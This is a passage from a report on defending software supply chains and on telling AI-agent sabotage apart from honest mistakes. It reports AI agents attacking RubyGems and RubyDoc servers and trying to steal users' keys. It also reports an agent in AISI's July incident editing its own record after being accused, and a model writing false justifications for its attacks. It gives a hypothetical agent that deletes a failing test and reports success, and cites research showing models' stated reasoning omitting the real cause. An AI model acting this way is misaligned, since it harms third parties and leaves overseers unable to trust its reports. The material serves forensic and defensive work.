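Impact analysis predicts which parts of a system a change could affect, so that reviewers know which dependents to examine or test. Doing this by hand takes longer than most reviews allow. Kamalı and colleagues propose an AI agent that would run the analysis on every pull request before human review begins.

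The agent would start with the changed code, the task description and information about module dependencies. It would trace which modules the change could reach and calculate how central the altered component is. It would then look for changes in the component's interface, behaviour, speed and compatibility with older versions. Its report would classify each effect by type and scope, from a single module to several services.

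Three other agents would work at the same time. One would check whether the change matches the task, another would estimate the risk of bugs from the files' history, and the third would run the code. A fifth agent would combine the four reports, keeping any disagreements visible, and a person would make the final decision.

Kamalı and colleagues give the example of a change to a default timeout, which is how long a program waits for a reply before giving up. The edit might replace one number, but the agent should rate its impact as high because many modules rely on that number. Such an edit could do outsized harm in a shared component, yet a reviewer who judged it by length would pay it little attention.

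Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Kamalı and colleagues call it a vision and leave its evaluation to future research, though they cite earlier work on several of its parts. They also say the impact agent could label a harmful change safe. Language models are less reliable at using information in the middle of a long input, so an agent analysing a change to 50 files might overlook an altered interface. The wrong label could be worse than no analysis if a reviewer relied on it and skipped the affected modules. Kamalı and colleagues would have the system warn about very large changes and require a person to handle them.

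A team could avoid part of this problem by having an ordinary program list the dependents from the dependency graph, as described earlier. The AI agent would then only have to judge how the change affects them. The list would still be wrong if the graph were incomplete. Even a perfect analysis would show only how far an edit reaches, so a repair to the date library would trigger the same warning as sabotage of the same line.

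### Signed records of how a release was built

After a merge, a build system turns the source code into a package. It can attach a signed record, often called provenance, stating which source code and build process produced the package. Developers who depend on the package can check the record and reject a version that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. Such checks could help against attacks like ChainDrop, in which many malicious releases had no matching change in the public source code.

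A package with a valid record can still be malicious. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, describes an attack in which an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The packages carried valid records naming the correct repository and build process because the attacker had compromised the build itself.

A misaligned agent with legitimate access wouldn't need to compromise anything. If reviewers approved its bad edit, the record would correctly show that the package came from approved code. The record wouldn't prevent the harm, but it would help investigators trace the release to an exact version of the source. Maintainers have to set up the signing, dependents have to decide what to do about packages without records, and someone has to check the records for them to offer much protection.

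### Gradual release

Gradual release means sending a new version to a small share of users and watching for problems before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. After the accident, CrowdStrike promised to release such files gradually.

Releasing in stages is less effective against faults that take time to notice. As calculated earlier, a smaller group of users takes longer to discover a rare fault, so total exposure before discovery is about the same. Staging reduces exposure after discovery, because fewer people are using the bad version while the team withdraws it. The first stage also has to last long enough for somebody to notice the fault, and a missing check with no visible effect could get through every stage.

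Releasing a new version slowly leaves most users exposed for longer when that version fixes a serious flaw. It also requires control over who gets which version, which the maintainer of a public package usually lacks. They can publish a test version and hope that volunteers try it. Similarly, test editions of Linux usually receive new packages first, which is largely why the xz backdoor reached so few ordinary users.

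### Waiting before updating

Projects that depend on a public package can protect themselves by refusing any version less than a few days old. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites the programmer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which malicious versions of several popular packages disappeared within hours.

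Of the seven attacks described earlier, people noticed four within a day (debug and chalk, LiteLLM, axios, and ChainDrop), so a three-day wait would have protected most dependents from those. The other three went unnoticed for five weeks to nine months, and waiting a week wouldn't have stopped any of them. GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. Subtle sabotage by a coding agent would probably also go unnoticed until after the waiting period.

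Willison (2026) lists seven package managers, the programs that install packages, that added or improved a waiting-period option between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm and pip. But few projects turned the option on when it was off by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 adopted a waiting period in the ten months to April 2026, most often seven days. The study didn't measure whether waiting prevented any attacks. GitHub has since made three days the default.

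Waiting also delays repairs. Dependabot exempts security updates from its default wait, but a security fix that nobody has labelled as one would still arrive late. The method also relies on somebody examining new versions during the wait. Security firms and automated scanners do much of this, but users reported the tampered LiteLLM releases. If every user waited three days, some faults would come to light three days later. Large companies could help by running new versions early on isolated machines that hold no real passwords or customer data.

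### Reversing a bad release

The harm from a bad version can depend largely on how quickly it is withdrawn, as the first LiteLLM attack showed. A team responsible for a shared component can prepare by keeping the previous version ready to restore and making sure somebody has the authority to act at any hour. It should also release unrelated changes separately, so that removing one doesn't undo an important repair. This preparation takes some staff time, but it works equally well against mistakes and sabotage, and the team can act before establishing which it was.

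Restoring the old code doesn't undo everything the new code did. After Heartbleed, websites needed new encryption keys as well as new software. A change to how a program stores data can leave the old version unable to read what the new one wrote. Before merging a change, reviewers should therefore ask whether the team could reverse its effects. If not, the change needs a closer review and a slower release.

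## Telling sabotage from an honest mistake

When a shared component turns out to be faulty, its team should restore the last good version, keep an untouched copy of the bad one, and then work out what happened. Suppose the hypothetical date library has put the wrong day on invoices, and the team learns that a coding agent edited the line responsible. To conclude that the agent sabotaged the library, the team would have to answer four separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

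| Question | Main evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which change caused the failure? | Version histories, lists of what each application installed, tests of older versions | The failure may appear far from the change, or need two changes together |
| Who or what wrote it? | Accounts, marks left by tools, session logs | Someone may have stolen the account or pasted in an agent's code |
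| Who approved it? | Review and merge records | An approval doesn't prove that anybody read the code |
| Did the author intend harm? | Reasons given at the time, the author's other work, replays | A mistake and an act of sabotage can produce identical code |

Investigators can often answer some of these questions but not others. In the xz Utils case, they could see which account had published the backdoor, but they couldn't determine from its name who was using it.

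### Tracing a failure back to a change

High fan-in makes the change harder to find because the failures appear in the dependents. A team whose invoices have the wrong date will look first at its own recent edits. The forty applications also install the new version of the library on different days, so their failures can look like unrelated bugs.

If an application's 80 dependencies have each changed 25 times since it last worked, 2,000 changes could have caused the fault, besides the team's own edits. Programmers narrow such a list by bisection. They test a version from the middle of the history, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. Eleven tests are enough for 2,000 changes in a single sequence, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. With many packages, the team would first compare the lists of installed versions from the last good build and the first bad one, then search the packages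 whose versions differ.

Bisection needs a failure that the team can reproduce. They can't test for a missing check like the one behind Heartbleed until somebody knows about it. Bisection can also identify the wrong change. If an edit makes an application handle late-evening times for the first time, bisection will point to that edit, even if the fault has been in the date library for a year.

Fan-in helps trace a fault once the teams compare their bug reports. If applications that use the calendar, invoice and log packages all show the wrong day, the date library is the obvious place to look because all three packages depend on it. No team could see this from its own application. A company can collect such reports in one place, but the users of a public library mostly don't know each other.

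### Debian's predictable keys

In May 2006, the volunteer who maintained the OpenSSL package for Debian removed some code from it. Computers running the altered version created encryption keys from such a small range that an attacker could try them all. The first affected version appeared in September 2006, and the Debian developer Luciano Bello found the flaw in May 2008. By then the flaw had also reached Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian.

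Installing a corrected version didn't fix weak keys that already existed. People had also copied weak keys to machines that had never run Debian, and no dependency graph would have shown those copies. For *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009), Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers and found weak keys on 751. Nearly six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start of the study were still vulnerable.

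The public records contained an ordinary explanation for the edit. A user had complained that the code triggered warnings in a tool for finding programming errors. Before removing the code, the maintainer asked on an OpenSSL mailing list what people thought of the idea, and a member of the OpenSSL team replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging. Someone who saw only the edit could reasonably have suspected an intelligence agency, because the change was short, disabled the protection that mattered most, and left everything apparently working.

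A saboteur would be unlikely to ask experts, in public, about the exact lines he planned to remove. He might do it to create an alibi, but nothing else suggested sabotage, and an honest mistake is the usual explanation. The maintainer's message is the most persuasive evidence because he wrote it two years before anyone suspected a problem, and an explanation written after the discovery would have been much weaker.

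The approval is harder to assess. The maintainer had the authority to change Debian's package, and the OpenSSL developer had answered a general question without formally reviewing the final edit. Each could reasonably have thought the other had considered the consequences.

### Unauthorised code at Juniper

In December 2015, Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in the software on some of its firewalls. One alteration let outsiders log in as administrators. Another, dating from 2012, let someone with the right knowledge decrypt private traffic, so customers had been exposed for about three years.

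In the Debian case, everyone knew who had made the change and only had to judge why. At Juniper, few people doubted that somebody had added the hidden login deliberately, because such code is very hard to write by accident and the company said it had not authorised it. But Juniper did not name a culprit.

News reports in 2020 said Juniper had told members of the US Congress that an unnamed national government was responsible. In September 2021, Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The Bloomberg report came almost six years after the announcement and about nine years after the first alteration.

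Even that doesn't fully show who was responsible. The 2012 alteration was to an encryption component that many experts already suspected the US National Security Agency had designed with a weakness, so one party may have supplied the weakness and another taken it over. Investigators who look for a single culprit can miss this.

### The RubyGems uploads of May 2026

On 11 and 12 May 2026, unknown accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main public registry for Ruby packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Many of the packages collected public pages from the websites of London councils, including Lambeth and Southwark.

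Security companies could not work out the purpose of the packages described in The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). Socket, quoted in the article, observed that the packages did not seem designed to compromise large numbers of developers, and that many had few or no downloads. Finding the packages was easier than explaining them, because investigators did not know who had written them or why.

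Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) publicly linked the packages to OpenAI four months later, on 11 September, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first discovering that AI agents had probably uploaded the packages. They spoke to RubyGems staff, but based their analysis entirely on the public packages.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author. An AI-text detector also rated a sample as entirely machine-written. This evidence is fairly weak, because anyone could have typed "oai", and the detector's rating doesn't show whose AI wrote the text.

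The better evidence came from another incident, in which agents had taken over a little-used German wiki to share answers to their tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that packages uploaded to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages fetched different but similar files by the same methods.

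In a blog post, Willison (2026) considered the resemblance to the wiki incident the most convincing evidence. The resemblance would also have been hard to fake, because Kitts and two co-authors did not publish their findings about the wiki until September. An impostor in June would have had to find an obscure wiki independently and copy its list of files.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, saying they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The company added that this appeared to be part of a training run and that it was in touch with RubyGems. But RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages, according to Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI didn't say in its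 statement how many its agents had uploaded.

The main remaining dispute is over the word "benign". Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had also run their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, and had tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw. They don't know whether any theft succeeded. Both accounts can be partly right, because stealing keys is harmful even when the assignment is as harmless as collecting council agendas. Without the agents' written reasoning, the researchers couldn't say why the agents chose these methods.

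Willison quotes a code comment in which one agent called its own code a "malicious crawler". The pages it collected were public, and the agent may have picked up the phrase from security writing, so the comment may not be the confession it looks like. An agent's own words can make its behaviour look better or worse than it was.

It is also unclear when OpenAI knew about the attack. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet, and that both possibilities are bad.

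Access to internal records made a large difference in the Hugging Face case. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), an outside team from METR and Redwood Research took six days to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had organised themselves and broken in. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### What an agent's session can reveal

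Investigators can ask whether a human suspect had debts, a grudge or a second employer, but those questions are of little use with an agent unless somebody trained or tricked it to do harm. However, a full session log contains everything the agent read, every command it ran and every result it saw. Nobody has such a complete record of what the Debian maintainer looked at before his edit.

The log may show that the agent was following instructions hidden in a bug report, in which case the team should look for whoever wrote them. If it instead showed that the agent working on the date library ran a test for times close to midnight, saw it fail, deleted it and reported that everything passed, that would be good evidence of deception, whatever explanation the agent gave. It still wouldn't show that the agent intended to make invoices wrong, because the agent might only have been trying to finish.

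Investigators can then search for other work by the same model, but a repeated mistake is weaker evidence of sabotage from a model than from a person. A programmer who made the same odd mistake in five unrelated projects would look suspicious. A model may repeat one in five hundred projects without intending sabotage, because every copy learned the same bad habit.

The faults would be more worrying if they were concentrated in shared components or in files that nobody reviewed. Even then, investigators should compare them with faults in equally difficult code, since shared components may be harder to edit correctly. Investigators also have to search for the right signs. Anthropic's search for attacks on outside systems, for example, would probably have missed a quiet edit to a library.

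### Replaying the session

An investigator can closely recreate the situation in which an agent made a bad edit by restoring the same version of the model and the text it had in front of it, then letting it continue many times. Models produce somewhat different output each time, so one replay proves little. If the bad line appears in 30 of 50 replays, the model has a strong tendency to write it in that situation. If it never appears in 50, the true rate could still be almost 6%, and the original edit may have been a rare event.

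Replays are more informative when investigators change only one thing. Suppose the log shows that the agent had read a message about plans to replace it with another model. The bad line appears in 12 of 50 replays with that message and in 2 of 50 without it. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and an honest mistake about dates shouldn't depend on whether the agent has read about its replacement. But any irrelevant message might distract a model and cause more mistakes, so the investigators should also try an unrelated message of similar length, such as one about the office car park. AISI's researchers varied the information in a similar way when they replayed the July 2026 incident.

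Replaying the task has practical limits. Developers retire old models, and a replay with a newer one does not test the model under suspicion. Websites and other services that the agent used may respond differently the second time, unless somebody saved the original responses. The model may also recognise the replay as a test and behave better than it did in the original task.

### The limits of stated reasoning

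An agent's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the result, even though it looks like a record of the agent's thoughts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint had evidently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but they show that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause.

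An explicit plan to damage the date library would be strong evidence of intent, although the investigators would have to consider whether the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. Finding no plan would be weaker evidence of innocence, because a one-line edit may need no written planning and Mythos 5 wrote many false justifications for its attacks.

Asking the agent afterwards is even less useful, because a new session normally has no memory of the old one. If the investigators show it the log and ask why it made the edit, it can only infer the answer from the same text they are reading, though it may do this well.

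### How common mistakes affect the verdict

Investigators have to weigh suspicious evidence against the large number of ordinary errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 serious faults in agents' code is sabotage, and an investigator finds a clue 20 times as likely to appear after sabotage as after a mistake. The odds of sabotage rise from 1:999 to 20:999, which is still a probability of about 2%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to about 29%, and a third to about 89%.

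Clues from one session are often not independent. An agent that deleted a failing test would probably also write a misleading summary, whether it was hiding sabotage or just a failure to do the job. Counting the deletion and the summary as two separate clues would overstate the evidence for sabotage. The starting rate of sabotage is also unknown, and it could be much lower or higher than one in 1,000.

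A team can act before it is certain of sabotage. Suspending the agent's permission to edit shared code for a week causes little disruption and may be sensible even if the probability of sabotage is only 2%. Publicly accusing an AI developer of supplying a saboteur would need far stronger evidence.

### The person who merged the change

In public projects, the developer who merges an agent's work has usually also assigned the task, and may have edited the code before merging it. Investigators should therefore compare the agent's last version with the merged code. If the bad line appears only in the merged code, someone other than the agent added it.

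Sometimes an agent writes a bad line because a person asked for it. A malicious employee could instruct an agent to weaken a check and later blame the agent, and the instructions in the session log would be the best evidence against the employee. Most people who approve a bad edit will simply have missed it. A merge two minutes after the pull request opened suggests haste, which is a reason to improve the review process, not evidence that the approver intended sabotage.

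Responsibility can also extend beyond the project. The AI Incident Database's entry on AISI's July incident, *Incident 1633*, lists the companies that developed the models separately from the government body that ran them. A company conducting an internal investigation should make the same distinction, because the developer may have to correct the model while the company corrects the permissions it gave the agent.

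### Records to keep beforehand

RubyGems had another problem with evidence in November 2026, when it disclosed a serious and apparently unrelated flaw in its registry. Its maintainers checked 29,100 packages published between 5 October and 4 November and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. But they couldn't rule out earlier attempts, because they hadn't recorded the contents of uploads or kept their logs for long enough, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026). Debian's flaw lasted 20 months, so a month of records would have covered only a small part of that time.

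A team responsible for shared code should keep:

- the exact source code, build record and dependency versions for each release, and the date each application installed it
- the model's name and version, its settings, its permissions, and the person who assigned the task
- everything the agent read, each command with its result, and its written reasoning where the developer provides it
- the agent's original change, before anyone edited it
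- the names of the people and AI systems that reviewed the change, their comments, and the time of each approval
- all test results, including results from tests that somebody later deleted
- the reason for the change, written before the merge

The agent must not be able to alter these records. In AISI's July incident, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub after someone accused it. Copying the log to a separate system as the agent works prevents that.

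Keeping everything for years would be expensive and risky, because session logs can contain passwords and customers' data. A reasonable compromise is to remove that information, keep full logs for several years when a session changed a shared component or a build tool, and delete the rest sooner. The team also needs to save any outside responses it would want for a replay, and ask the AI developer how long the model will remain available.
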